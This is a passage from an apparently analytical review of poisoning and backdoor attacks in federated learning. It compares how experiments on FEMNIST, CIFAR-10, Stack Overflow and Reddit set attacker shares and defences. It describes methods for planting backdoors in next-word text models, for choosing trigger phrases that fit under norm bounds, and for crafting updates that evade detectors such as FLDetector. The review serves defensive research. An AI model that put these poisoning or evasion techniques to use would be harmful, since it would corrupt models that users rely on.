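If the attacker cannot bypass norm bounding, the attacker's total possible push on the model is the same in both cohorts. When updates are limited to length L and all n clients in a cohort have equal weight, one attacker can move the average by at most L/n. In the small cohort, 2.5 selections can move the model by a total of 2.5 × L/50, or 0.05L. In the large cohort, 250 selections can move it by 250 × L/5,000, which is also 0.05L. The larger cohort includes attackers 100 times as often but dilutes each of them by the same factor. A few larger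 pushes may still affect the model differently from many small ones.

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested the effect of cohort size with 1% of clients compromised. As the arithmetic predicts, they found no noticeable effect, except that larger cohorts made model poisoning more damaging under plain averaging. However, they report cohorts of 25 to 50 clients in their cross-device experiments. Doubling the cohort from 25 to 50 raises the proportion of rounds with an attacker from 22% to 39%, but a cohort of 5,000 is 100 times the size of their largest. Their results are consistent with cohort size making little difference once updates are bounded, but they didn't test the sizes that Google uses.

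Small cohorts create a different problem for defences that assume most clients are honest, because attackers who are a minority of the population can by chance be a majority of one cohort. Mozaffari and colleagues selected 25 clients per round and tested attacker shares of up to 30%. At 30%, attackers make up more than half of the cohort in about 1.7% of rounds, or about 17 of the 1,000 rounds they ran on FEMNIST. In those rounds, the attackers can control a defence such as the median, which takes the middle value for each parameter.

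Allouah, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024), in *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, give a cohort size that is large enough to avoid this problem. Suppose a defence tolerates attackers up to a share a of the cohort, where a is larger than M but less than one half. The attackers stay within that share in all T rounds, with probability at least p, if

n ≥ ln(T / (1 − p)) / D

D = a × ln(a / M) + (1 − a) × ln((1 − a) / (1 − M))

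D measures how far the tolerated share is from the true one. For 500 rounds, a probability of 99% and a defence that tolerates 40%, the formula requires 10 clients per round when M is 1%, 35 when it is 10%, and 200 when it is 25%. Smaller cohorts may also be safe, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. If a tester simulates 25% attackers with 25 clients per round, the results may reflect the rounds in which attackers happen to exceed the tolerated share more than the defence's usual performance.

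### Attackers on a fixed schedule

Many experiments do not select attackers at random. In *Neurotoxin* (2022), a study of long-lasting backdoors, the main experiments place exactly one compromised device in each attacked round. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) acknowledges in an appendix that the number of attackers would vary in practice, but defends fixed schedules on the grounds that their results vary less and are easier to compare.

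A fixed schedule implies a compromised share, which readers can calculate. If one attacker appears every r rounds in a cohort of n, the equivalent share is

M = 1 / (r × n)

Including one attacker in every round of 50 clients is equivalent to having attackers make up 2% of the population, which is 200 times the limit that Shejwalkar and colleagues propose for model poisoning. With 5,000 clients per round, one attacker per round is equivalent to 0.02%.

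*Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) compared attackers who take part on a fixed schedule with attackers selected at random, using equal shares of attackers. The experiments used handwritten digits from 3,383 writers and selected 30 clients per round, so one attacker in every round corresponds to 3.3% of clients, and one in every tenth round to 0.33%. Backdoors behaved similarly under both methods, although the fixed schedule was slightly more effective.

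One possible reason is that random selection leaves gaps. If 3.3% of clients are attackers, a random cohort contains no attacker in 36% of rounds and two or more in 26%. At 0.33%, attacked rounds are about ten rounds apart on average, but roughly one gap in twenty is longer than 30 rounds, which gives honest clients more time to overwrite the backdoor. The comparison by Sun and colleagues suggests that a fixed schedule is a tolerable simplification if it matches the intended share of attackers. Putting an attacker in every round while describing attackers as rare is a larger error.

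Chen and colleagues criticize fixed schedules more strongly and support their view with two calculations, both for 100 clients of which the server selects 10 per round. In the first, they calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients in a round with 99% probability must control 71 of the 100. This is correct if the server can select the same client twice in a round, but it normally cannot, so 69 are enough. The difference is too small to affect their argument, but the requirement is very strict. An attacker who accepts an average of four malicious clients per round needs only 40, and an attacker who wants at least one in 99% of rounds needs 36.

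They also calculate the chance of an attack that lasts five rounds as 0.1⁵, or 0.001%, and call it almost impossible. But that is the chance that the server selects one particular client in five particular rounds in a row, and an attacker with several clients does not need the same one selected each time. If the attacker controls 10 of the 100 clients, which is within the range that Chen and colleagues call practical, the chance that a round includes at least one of them is 67%. The chance that this happens in five particular rounds in a row is 0.67⁵, or about 13%. Over 500 rounds, at least one such run is almost certain.

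The calculation rules out schedules in which the same client attacks round after round, but a group could still attack over many rounds, consecutive or not. *Thinking Two Moves Ahead* (2022) describes a backdoor attack designed for large populations in which attackers get few opportunities. The attacker predicts other users' updates and chooses changes that those users are unlikely to overwrite.

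Rare selection also limits what an attacker can learn, because in a cross-device system only selected clients receive the current model. The attack by Xie and colleagues adjusts its strength based on how the model has changed over the previous 50 rounds. In their simulation, the server selects 10% of all clients, so an average cohort of 144 contains 24 fake clients, and the attacker can see practically every version of the model. If an attacker controlled 0.01% of clients and the server selected 50 clients per round, the attacker would see only two or three versions in 500 rounds and could not make this adjustment.

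### Settings for the Spanish keyboard model

An attacker who controlled 0.01% of the 4.21 million phones used to train Gboard's 2023 model for Spanish in Spain would have 421 phones. With 6,500 phones in each round, at least one of the attacker's phones would take part in 48% of rounds, and together they would contribute about 1,235 updates over the 1,900 rounds.

A FEMNIST simulation with 34,000 clients and a cohort of 50 cannot reproduce both a realistic share of compromised clients and a realistic frequency of attacks. With three compromised clients, the share is about right, but attackers appear in only 0.4% of rounds. Raising the number to 442 puts attackers in 48% of rounds, but they then make up 1.3% of the clients. Using three is better for testing norm bounding enforced by the server, where the attackers' average share of the updates matters most, while 442 is better for testing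 unbounded updates, where the frequency of attacks matters more.

Stack Overflow has enough users to match both. A tester could select 6,500 of its 342,477 users per round and compromise 34 of them in total, although each round would take much longer to simulate. But over 1,900 rounds, the average user would take part 36 times, whereas the Spanish model accepted at most three contributions from any phone. A defence that tracks each client's behaviour over time would therefore have far more information about the attackers than in the real deployment.

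## Attacks that lower overall accuracy: how results change with the dataset

In published tests, the effect of untargeted poisoning ranges from no loss of accuracy to accuracy no better than random guessing. The number of attackers explains part of this range. The dataset, the training method and the attack also matter, and most experiments change several of them at once.

### The attacks and the aggregation rules

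In these tests, data poisoning means label flipping. With C classes numbered from 0 to C − 1, the attacker relabels class y as C − 1 − y, so an image from FEMNIST's class 0 gets the label 61. In a variant, the attacker trains a separate model and gives each example the label to which that model assigns the lowest probability. Shejwalkar and colleagues found that, on FEMNIST, this variant does less damage when the attacker's model has a different design from the server's.

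Model poisoners choose their updates directly. The main attacks differ in the update they send.

| Attack | Malicious update |
|---|---|
| Little Is Enough | the average honest update plus a small multiple of the honest updates' standard deviation |
| Fang | the opposite direction to the average honest update, as large as the defence lets through |
| Dynamic optimisation | the average honest update plus a push in a direction suited to the dataset, as large as the defence lets through |
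| Projected gradient ascent | the result of training the model to make more errors, rescaled to pass the defence |
| PoisonedFL | a push in one random direction, the same in every round |

The Fang attack and the Fang split come from the same 2020 study. These differences hardly matter against plain averaging, because an attacker can send an update of any size.

Three defences appear in most of the tests: norm bounding, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum. Like Krum, Multi-Krum picks the update closest to its neighbours. It then repeats the choice among the remaining updates and averages all its picks. With 50 clients and one attacker, it averages 45 updates.

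Researchers usually set the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum for the true number of attackers, which a real server would not know. When that number is zero, the trimmed mean drops nothing and is the same as plain averaging. This may be why both rules reached 86.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10 without an attack in tests by Shejwalkar and colleagues, while the median, which has no such setting, reached 84.2%. A server that always trimmed some values as a precaution might get lower accuracy than these tests suggest.

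### Plain averaging with few attackers

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested plain averaging on three datasets. Attackers made up 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning. The accuracies below come from their paper's introduction.

| | FEMNIST | CIFAR-10 | Purchase100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | LeNet | VGG9, a deeper image network | network with one hidden layer |
| Clients | 34,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
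| Cohort | 50 | 25 | 25 |
| Rounds | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
| Passes over local data per round | 5 | 2 | 5 |
| Accuracy without attack | 83.4% | 86.6% | 85.4% |
| Accuracy under data poisoning | 81.4% | 85.1% | 85.3% |
| Accuracy under model poisoning | 73.4% | 82.9% | 76.4% |
| Impact of data poisoning | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
| Impact of model poisoning | 10.0 | 3.7 | 9.0 |

Earlier researchers had argued that a single malicious client can stop a model trained with plain averaging from learning anything. These results show that a model can still reach a useful accuracy when attackers are rare, mainly because most small cohorts contain no attackers. But the paper's description of plain averaging as "highly robust" is a stretch, because model poisoning by one client in 10,000 increased the number of errors by about 60% on both FEMNIST and Purchase100.

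In the abstract of their preprint, Shejwalkar and colleagues wrote that federated learning is highly robust "even without any defenses". In the abstract of the version for a 2022 security conference, they wrote instead that it is highly robust even with simple, low-cost defences, a claim their results support much better. The stronger claim about plain averaging is still in the introduction.

They also simulated data poisoning among institutions and found no effect, even with plain averaging. The attackers were a small percentage of the institutions' users, so honest records far outnumbered poisoned ones. They did not test model poisoning in this setting because they thought an attacker was unlikely to control a bank's or hospital's systems for long enough.

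### Conflicting figures for FEMNIST

In their results section, Shejwalkar and colleagues give different losses for the same attacks on FEMNIST, this time from a starting accuracy of 82.3%.

| | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction | 2 points | 10 points |
| Results section | about 5 points | about 2 points |

A different attack is worse in each set of figures, and the published version repeats both sets. The starting accuracies also differ between the introduction (83.4% for FEMNIST and 85.4% for Purchase100) and an appendix (82.4% and 81.2%). With a starting accuracy of 81.2%, model poisoning would lower accuracy on Purchase100 by 4.8 points instead of 9.

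For data poisoning, a loss of 2 points seems more likely than 5. In a separate experiment, Shejwalkar and colleagues varied the amount of poisoned data and described the impact on FEMNIST as negligible with up to 1% of clients compromised, even when each attacker held 1,000 times the average client's data, or about 20,000 images. Attackers held the same amount in the main experiment, so a 5-point loss with only 0.1% of clients compromised would be hard to reconcile with this result.

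For model poisoning, both figures could be correct for different runs, because the accuracy loss depends heavily on when the server first selects an attacker. Anyone citing the paper for the damage on FEMNIST should give both.

### Norm bounding at realistic shares

With norm bounding, the trimmed mean or Multi-Krum, no attack at these realistic shares of attackers lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point on any of the three datasets. Shejwalkar and colleagues say in their results section that the loss stayed below one point even when attackers made up 1% of clients, but in their introduction they claim this only for "most" settings.

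They also ran training for 5,000 rounds, with model poisoners making up 0.1% of clients, to see whether slow poisoning would eventually work. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected. Norm bounding lost less than 5 points of accuracy.

With 10% attackers, the defences began to differ. On FEMNIST, attacks did more damage to the trimmed mean than to norm bounding, but on CIFAR-10 they damaged both about equally. In theory, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum withstand up to 25% attackers, while norm bounding has no comparable guarantee.

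Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that norm bounding is enough to protect production systems against untargeted poisoning, and that more elaborate rules are probably not worth using. One of their reasons is computing time. Norm bounding measures each update once, while Multi-Krum compares every pair of updates, which they consider too slow for cohorts of up to 5,000 clients.

The computation Multi-Krum needs looks manageable for keyboard models. With Gboard's cohort of 6,500, it would compare about 21 million pairs of updates. For a model with 2.4 million parameters, this takes about 50 trillion multiplications, which a modern graphics processor can do in seconds. Secure aggregation is the larger obstacle because it hides the individual updates that Multi-Krum has to compare.

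### Why MNIST makes defences look strong

Khan and colleagues call some datasets intrinsically robust, meaning that an attack does little damage on them whatever the defence. When they tested the trimmed mean defence against the Fang attack with 20% of clients malicious, accuracy fell by less than 1 point on MNIST and by up to 50 points on CIFAR-10. A researcher who used only MNIST would have concluded that the trimmed mean works very well.

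Other experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that much of MNIST's apparent robustness comes from the training method. Some used FedSGD, an older alternative to federated averaging in which each client takes only one training step per round, so the model needs many more rounds to learn. The table lists the results they report for the trimmed mean under the Fang attack.

| Dataset | Training method | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy under attack | Attack impact |
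|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | federated averaging | 98% | 96% | 2 |
| MNIST | FedSGD | 92% | 80% | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST | FedSGD | 75.2% | 64% | 11 |
| FEMNIST | federated averaging | 82% | 66% | 16 |
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet model | not stated | 70.8% | 42.7% | 28 |

(The 2-point loss on MNIST conflicts slightly with their statement that it lost less than 1 point.)

With FedSGD, attacks reduced accuracy about as much on MNIST as on the harder Fashion-MNIST. Training with FedSGD took 2,000 rounds, while federated averaging reached 98% accuracy in 50, so the attackers had 40 times as many rounds to interfere. About 40% of the 50 defence papers in the survey by Khan and colleagues used FedSGD. Their results probably overstate the damage that the same attack would do to a faster method, whereas using an easy dataset such as MNIST biases a test towards understating the damage.

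The choice of model also seems to matter. The attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by up to 50 points in one experiment and 28 in another that used AlexNet, an older image network. "Trimmed mean on CIFAR-10" is therefore too vague a description for comparing results across papers.

### Losses that overall accuracy hides

Attacks may lower accuracy much more for some people and classes than for others. On FEMNIST, Khan and colleagues found that most individual writers had lower accuracy under attack than the overall 66%. Only 4% of the papers they surveyed reported results for individual clients.

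They also made CIFAR-10 uneven by removing 90% of the images from every class except one. Under attack, overall accuracy then fell 20 points, from 68% to 48%, compared with 28 points when the classes were equal in size. Accuracy on the common class, which dominated the average, fell from 86.2% to 64.3%. The reported averages imply that accuracy on the nine rare classes fell by more than half, from about 48% to 23%. Accuracy on the rare letters in FEMNIST could fall in the same way.

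### FLDetector and how it can fail

FLDetector tries to identify malicious clients and remove them. It predicts each client's next update from that client's previous one:

predicted update = previous update + H × (change in the global model since then)

H is an estimate of how updates change as the model changes. A client whose updates are repeatedly far from the prediction gets a high suspicion score. If the scores form two distinct groups, the server removes the clients in the group with the higher average and restarts training.

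Khan and colleagues tested FLDetector on data with slightly altered images or labels. It caught every attacker on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST without flagging any honest client, but it caught none on FEMNIST. The researchers attribute this to differences between the writers, which spread the honest updates further apart and make malicious ones harder to detect.

They then designed an attack against FLDetector itself. Each malicious client calculates the update that FLDetector will predict and sends it with a small change, about as large as an honest client's usual deviation. The table shows the share of attackers that FLDetector missed when 20% of clients were malicious.

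| Dataset | Altered data | Tailored attack, federated averaging | Tailored attack, FedSGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0% | 100% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | not tested | 67% | 33% |
| FEMNIST | 100% | 100% | 100% |

An easy dataset helps FLDetector only if the attacker has not adapted to the defence. Against the tailored attack, FLDetector did as badly on MNIST as on FEMNIST, and better on CIFAR-10, the hardest of these tasks. With FedSGD, it also wrongly flagged 45% of honest clients as malicious on MNIST and 62% on Fashion-MNIST.

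Results from Xie and colleagues suggest that FLDetector can also work on FEMNIST. They ran it on 1,200 writers and 240 fake clients. The final model's error rate was 30.02% without an attack and 29.90% under each of four attacks, including the Fang attack. The identical rates suggest that FLDetector removed all the fake clients each time and left the same honest ones for retraining. The two groups used different numbers of writers and different training settings, and only Khan and colleagues altered the data, so it is unclear why their results differ.

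FLDetector suits institutions better than phones because it needs several recent updates from each client. Xie and colleagues had every client take part in all 300 rounds of the detection phase. Phones in the Spanish keyboard population had to wait at least 526 rounds between contributions.

### Repairing a model with FedRecover

FedRecover is meant to repair a model after the server has found the attackers. During the original training, the server stores every update and every version of the model. It then repeats the training without the attackers, but has the honest clients compute new updates only in some rounds and estimates their other updates from the stored ones.

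On the simpler datasets, FedRecover brought accuracy close to its level without an attack. In FedSGD tests by Khan and colleagues, accuracy rose from 80% to 91% on MNIST, compared with 92% without an attack, and from 64% to 72.7% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 75.2%. With federated averaging, accuracy recovered fully on both datasets. The repaired models remained 11 points below their original accuracy on FEMNIST and 19 points below it on CIFAR-10. On these two datasets, FedRecover fell short of the original accuracy even when the original training had contained no attack, so errors in its estimated updates account for at least part of the shortfall.

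Full recovery on an easy dataset may not be very useful either. With federated averaging on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, Khan and colleagues got the same accuracy by retraining from scratch for the same number of communication rounds. In another comparison, 40 rounds of retraining gave about 80% accuracy, while FedRecover gave 76% with the same amount of communication.

FedRecover also depends on detecting attackers correctly. When the server missed 30% of the attackers and wrongly removed 30% of the honest clients, accuracy recovered only to 67%, compared with 82% before the attack. Doubling the number of initial rounds with real updates raised the recovered accuracy to 70%.

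Storage would also be a problem at scale. Khan and colleagues needed about 200 gigabytes for MNIST with 100 clients. Storing the 12.35 million contributions to the Spanish keyboard model would take more than 100 terabytes. The server would also have to keep individual updates, which secure aggregation is designed to hide.

### Plain averaging on Stack Overflow

Khan and colleagues also attacked a next-word model trained on Stack Overflow over 1,500 rounds, with 50 of the dataset's 342,477 users taking part in each. The Fang attack seriously damaged plain averaging when 20% of users were malicious, but did no damage at low shares. They give the threshold as 5% in one sentence and 2% a few lines later.

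They contrast this with the 2022 paper, in which 0.01% of clients were enough to reduce accuracy on FEMNIST, CIFAR-10 and Purchase100, and they recommend using datasets designed for federated learning. The two papers used different attacks, so the contrast does not show that text models are harder to poison than image models. Shejwalkar and colleagues let attackers send updates so large that a single one could ruin a model.

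If 1% of Stack Overflow users were malicious, they would send about 750 updates over the whole run, and an attack of that strength could hardly have gone unnoticed. The attack on Stack Overflow must have been much weaker, or something else must have limited its effect. This could be the server's optimiser, Adam, which adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of recent updates and so prevents one huge update from causing an equally huge change.

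The experiment shows that one particular attack requires more than a few per cent of users to damage this model. Running the stronger attack on Stack Overflow and FEMNIST with the same optimiser would show whether the dataset affects the result.

### A later attack that broke every defence

PoisonedFL, the attack by Xie and colleagues, addresses a weakness in earlier attacks. On MNIST, they found that during roughly the last 1,500 rounds, the Fang attack reversed direction on more than 40% of the model's parameters from one round to the next, so much of its effect cancelled out.

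PoisonedFL picks a random direction for each parameter, up or down, and keeps it throughout training. Each round has three steps:

1. The attacker subtracts its own estimated contribution from the last change in the global model, to estimate how large the honest updates were for each parameter.
2. It sends an update with similar relative sizes, but with its own fixed directions.
3. It checks whether the model has moved in those directions over the last 50 rounds more often than chance would explain. If not, the defence is probably blocking the attack, so the attacker reduces the size of its updates by 30%.

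A model that moves far enough in any random direction stops working, so the attacker does not need to know the honest clients' data or the server's defence.

Xie and colleagues tested the attack with 1,440 clients, of which 240 (16.7%) were fake. The table gives the increase in error rate in percentage points. In the Fang tests, the attackers could also see every honest client's update, an advantage real attackers would not have.

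| Dataset | Fang: Multi-Krum | Fang: trimmed mean | Fang: norm bounding | PoisonedFL: Multi-Krum | PoisonedFL: trimmed mean | PoisonedFL: norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 73.2 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 6.5 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 62.5 | 70.0 | 70.8 |
| Purchase100 | 5.7 | 61.7 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 45.5 | 62.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 9.6 | 15.4 | 23.0 | 55.3 | 55.3 | 55.0 |
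| FEMNIST | 3.9 | 14.9 | 4.4 | 69.6 | 49.7 | 69.4 |

PoisonedFL reduced the accuracy of many of these models to that of random guessing, including models trained on MNIST. On Purchase100, about a third of its malicious updates got past Multi-Krum. FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates are inconsistent, classified all the fake clients as honest on every dataset because their updates were consistent.

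Xie and colleagues report the error of the final model, which includes any damage done after the model's accuracy peaked. Shejwalkar and colleagues use the highest accuracy in any round, so the two papers' losses are not directly comparable.

### Whether norm bounding is enough in production

PoisonedFL shows that norm bounding can fail completely, but with far more attackers and many more rounds than in the tests where it worked. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. With equal weights and updates limited to length L, attackers who make up a share M of clients and always push in the same direction can move the model over T rounds by an average total of at most

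M × T × L

| Setting | Rounds | Compromised share | Largest total push | Loss with norm bounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues | 500 | 0.01% | 0.05 L | at most 1 point |
| FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues | 500 | 1% | 5 L | less than 1 point |
| Long run, Shejwalkar and colleagues | 5,000 | 0.1% | 5 L | less than 5 points |
| MNIST, Xie and colleagues | 6,000 | 16.7% | 1,000 L | 88 points |
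| Spanish keyboard model | 1,900 | 0.01% | 0.19 L | unknown |
| Spanish keyboard model | 1,900 | 0.1% | 1.9 L | unknown |

This comparison is rough because L differs between systems and honest updates can correct some of the damage. The total push also doesn't determine the result on its own, since the two settings with a total of 5 L lost different amounts of accuracy. Still, an attacker with 0.1% of the Spanish keyboard's phones could push the model less than half as far as in the long test that lowered accuracy by under 5 points, and about 1/500 as far as in the test where norm bounding failed.

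The claim that norm bounding suffices is therefore plausible for a keyboard app with many users, where the operator verifies devices and attackers are rare. It has weaker support where anyone can register a device. Xie and colleagues tested PoisonedFL with fake clients making up as little as 1% of the total, on CIFAR-10, so they did not establish its effect at 0.01% or 0.1%. Running the attack at those shares on FEMNIST for several thousand rounds would be a fairer test of the claim than either group's main experiment.

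Like all these tests, the claim also assumes that a model poisoner cannot skip the clipping, though this might have been possible in Gboard's older system. The tests measure only overall accuracy, not errors on inputs that an attacker has chosen.

### Why the datasets give different results

Khan and colleagues attribute the differences mostly to the difficulty of the task. This fits their own results, in which accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10 than on FEMNIST and more on FEMNIST than on MNIST, but not the Purchase100 results in the table by Xie and colleagues. Without an attack, the trimmed mean had a lower error rate on Purchase100 (8.4%) than on Fashion-MNIST (15.4%), yet the Fang attack raised that rate by 62 percentage points on Purchase100 and only 13 on Fashion-MNIST.

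The spread of honest updates better explains the trimmed mean results, because attackers can shift the average further when honest values are scattered. The comparison of the Fang and Dirichlet splits supports this, since changing only how Fashion-MNIST was divided tripled the attack's impact. But Purchase100 is hard to fit to this explanation too, because Xie and colleagues divided its records evenly among the clients, without making the clients deliberately different. Each client's update may still have been noisy, since it had about 150 records for 100 classes. Researchers could check this by measuring the distances between honest updates and reporting them along with the accuracy.

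On MNIST, a faster training method reduced the accuracy lost to the attack from 12 points to 2. A simulation that trains more slowly than the deployment is therefore likely to exaggerate the damage.

The strength of the attack made the largest difference. With norm bounding, the Fang attack lowered accuracy by 3 points on the most favourable dataset and 23 on the least favourable. On MNIST, switching from the Fang attack to PoisonedFL raised the accuracy loss from 3 points to 88. Even so, about 40% of the papers that Khan and colleagues surveyed used simple attacks such as random noise or label flipping. In tests by Xie and colleagues, random noise raised the error rate of norm bounding by less than one point on all five datasets.

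### Which rankings of defences hold

Norm bounding beats plain averaging against very large updates on every dataset tested. Under the random-noise attack, the accuracy of plain averaging fell to that of random guessing on all five datasets that Xie and colleagues used. This ranking should carry over to a deployment, because plain averaging doesn't limit how much one client can change the average, whatever the data.

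Whether norm bounding or the trimmed mean loses less accuracy under attack depends on the dataset. On FEMNIST, Shejwalkar and colleagues found that norm bounding lost less with 10% attackers, and Xie and colleagues found the same with 16.7% under the Fang attack. On CIFAR-10, Shejwalkar and colleagues found little difference, while Xie and colleagues found that the trimmed mean lost 8 points less under the Fang attack. A researcher who used only the Fang attack would therefore prefer norm bounding if they tested on FEMNIST and the trimmed mean if they tested on CIFAR-10.

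The ranking of the defences also changes with the attack. In the FEMNIST tests by Xie and colleagues, Multi-Krum lost the least accuracy under the Fang attack, followed by norm bounding and then the trimmed mean. The dynamic optimisation attack raised the error rate by 69 points with norm bounding but only 16 with the trimmed mean. Under PoisonedFL, the trimmed mean lost about 20 points less than either norm bounding or Multi-Krum. Multi-Krum's good results under the Fang attack are hard to interpret because Xie and colleagues used a different version of the attack against it.

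At the shares of compromised clients that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic, all three defences stayed within one percentage point of their normal accuracy, so the choice between them depends more on how much computation they need and whether they work with secure aggregation than on measured robustness. None of these comparisons used text, and the Stack Overflow experiment covered only plain averaging, so how the three defences rank on a keyboard model remains untested.

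## Backdoor attacks: how results change with the dataset

A backdoor can leave a model's overall accuracy almost unchanged, so researchers measure attack success, the share of the attacker's chosen inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wants. How long a backdoor lasts depends on the data honest clients hold. Clients with correctly labelled examples of the chosen inputs push the model back towards the right answer whenever they take part. If no honest client has such examples, little in the training data counteracts the backdoor, so the rarity of the chosen inputs matters more for a backdoor than the model's average accuracy on the dataset.

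### How honest examples erase a backdoor

In *Attack of the Tails*, Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020) tested backdoor attacks using inputs they call edge cases, which look easy but hardly ever occur in the training or test data. They varied the share of these examples that the attacker held and gave the rest to honest clients with correct labels. On all five datasets, the attack weakened as the attacker's share fell from 100% to 50% and then to 10%, though it was still fairly strong at 50%.

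In a text model, a backdoor can also persist because clients change only the parameters for words in their own text. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues, 2018) reports attacks on a next-word model in which 94% of the parameters were word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each word. If one user in 10,000 ever types the attacker's phrase, only about 1% of rounds with 100 users each will include such a user. Backdoors on common phrases such as "like driving" faded sooner, probably because training on other users' text overwrote them.

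Word frequency also affects how large the malicious update must be, which matters for norm bounding. Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained the model to complete "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious", then tried other words in place of "is" and "delicious".

| Last word of the trigger | Occurrences | Word to suggest | Occurrences | Length of update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is | 8.6 million | palatable | 1,000 | 89.5 |
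| is | 8.6 million | delicious | 11,000 | 53.3 |
| is | 8.6 million | amazing | 1.1 million | 37.3 |
| looks | 250,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 45.7 |
| tastes | 11,000 | delicious | 11,000 | 26.7 |

Replacing "is" with the much rarer "tastes" halved the norm of the update, so an attacker facing a norm bound can look for a phrase whose update fits within it.

### The dispute of 2018 to 2020

Bagdasaryan and colleagues introduced an attack called model replacement. If the server gives each update a weight of 1/100, an attacker can train a backdoored model, multiply its difference from the current model by 100 and send the result. Late in training, honest updates are small and roughly cancel out, so the new global model ends up close to the attacker's.

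"How To Backdoor Federated Learning" describes an attack on CIFAR-10 that made the model label certain cars, such as green cars or cars in front of a striped wall, as birds. Only the attacker had training images of those cars. When the server selected one attacker in a single round, attack success rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. On Reddit, controlling 0.01% of users was enough for an average success of 50% over 100 rounds, although the server would select one of those users only about once in that time. Data poisoning needed far more users for a similar effect. The number is 400, or 0.5%, in the paper's introduction, but 2.5% in its results section, which would be about 2,000.

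Sun and colleagues objected to the assumption that only the attacker holds the targeted examples. They used the EMNIST digits, divided by writer, and tried to make the model classify certain writers' 7s as 1s, while honest clients could hold the same 7s with correct labels. The attack became less effective when attackers made up less than 1% of clients. The backdoor was also harder to insert when it targeted more writers. Norm bounding with a limit of 3 largely stopped the attack, even when an attacker who knew the limit took part in every round. It hardly affected ordinary accuracy, because about 90% of honest updates had norms below 2 in most rounds.

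Wang and colleagues responded with backdoors that target edge cases. For digit recognition, they too had the attacker relabel 7s as 1s, but took the 7s from nineteenth- and twentieth-century Swedish church records, whose handwriting does not appear in EMNIST. For CIFAR-10, they labelled images of Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Their model poisoning attacks kept each update within the norm bound and got past every defence they tried, including Krum and Multi-Krum. Their data poisoning attacks got past norm bounding but usually failed against Krum and Multi-Krum.

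| Year | Dataset | Clients | Cohort | Attackers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | CIFAR-10 | 100 | 10 | one client in one round | almost 100% success, then a decline |
| 2018 | Reddit | 83,293 | 100 | 0.01% of clients, selected at random | 50% average success |
| 2019 | EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | one in every round | norm bounding largely stops the attack |
| 2020 | EMNIST digits | 3,383 | 30 | one every ten rounds | attack gets past norm bounding |
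| 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 200 | 10 | one every ten rounds | attack gets past norm bounding |
| 2020 | Sentiment140 | 1,948 | 10 | one every ten rounds | attack gets past norm bounding |

The two EMNIST results are consistent. Both groups used the same pair of digits, number of clients and cohort size. Wang and colleagues' attack succeeded even though they set a stricter norm bound (2) and used fewer attackers, probably because no honest client had similar 7s. The comparison is imperfect because they used a different model and split the data with a Dirichlet distribution (alpha 0.5) instead of by writer.

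Later tests also suggest that norm bounding's success on handwriting does not necessarily carry over to other data. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, repeated the attack by Sun and colleagues, which succeeded about 88% of the time on EMNIST without a defence. A norm limit of 5 plus a little noise reduced this to 16%. On Reddit comments, three different backdoors still had success rates of 60 to 70% under a limit of 10, and on the tweets of Sentiment140 the rate was about 43% under a limit of 15. The limits are not directly comparable because the models differ, but a tester who had used only handwriting would have expected the defence to work much better on text.

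Defences that block edge-case backdoors can also harm honest clients with unusual data. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest CIFAR-10 clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, and the defence Krum never selected those clients' updates. Krum blocked both the attacker and the clients whose data could have corrected the backdoor.

### Six datasets under idealised and practical settings

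Chen and colleagues ran one of the few backdoor comparisons to cover images, text and tables. They used CIFAR-10, FEMNIST, Purchase100, Texas100, AGNews (news articles on four topics) and IMDB (positive and negative film reviews). Each simulation had 100 clients, and attackers controlled 1, 3, 5, 7 or 10 of them. The server selected 10 clients per round and used plain averaging with no defence against poisoning.

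They tested four attacks on all six datasets:

- **Edge-case:** the attack by Wang and colleagues.
- **Replacement:** the attack by Bagdasaryan and colleagues.
- **Distributed:** each attacker trains on one part of a trigger, such as a quarter of a small patch.
- **Neurotoxin:** the attacker changes mainly parameters that honest updates rarely alter.

On the image datasets, they also tested two attacks that optimise the trigger or coordinate the attackers' updates.

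Most earlier papers report attack success in the final round, which may be unusually high or low. Chen and colleagues instead use the last tenth of training, which is 50 of 500 rounds for text and tables and 200 of 2,000 for images. If s₁ to s_R are the success rates in those R rounds, their two measures are

average success = (s₁ + … + s_R) / R

variation = √(((s₁ − average)² + … + (s_R − average)²) / R)

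They call the second measure a variance, but it is a standard deviation. An attack whose success alternates between 0% and 100% averages 50% with a standard deviation of 50 points, while one that stays at 50% has a standard deviation of zero. They also calculate both figures for ordinary accuracy to show whether the attack would be noticeable.

In the idealised tests, several attacks had close to 100% success on many of the datasets. In the practical ones, the results diverged:

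- On Texas100, the edge-case attack remained effective, while the other three were much weaker at every share of attackers.
- On Purchase100, the distributed attack reached a high success rate at one share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy collapsed at the same point. Replacement was largely ineffective.
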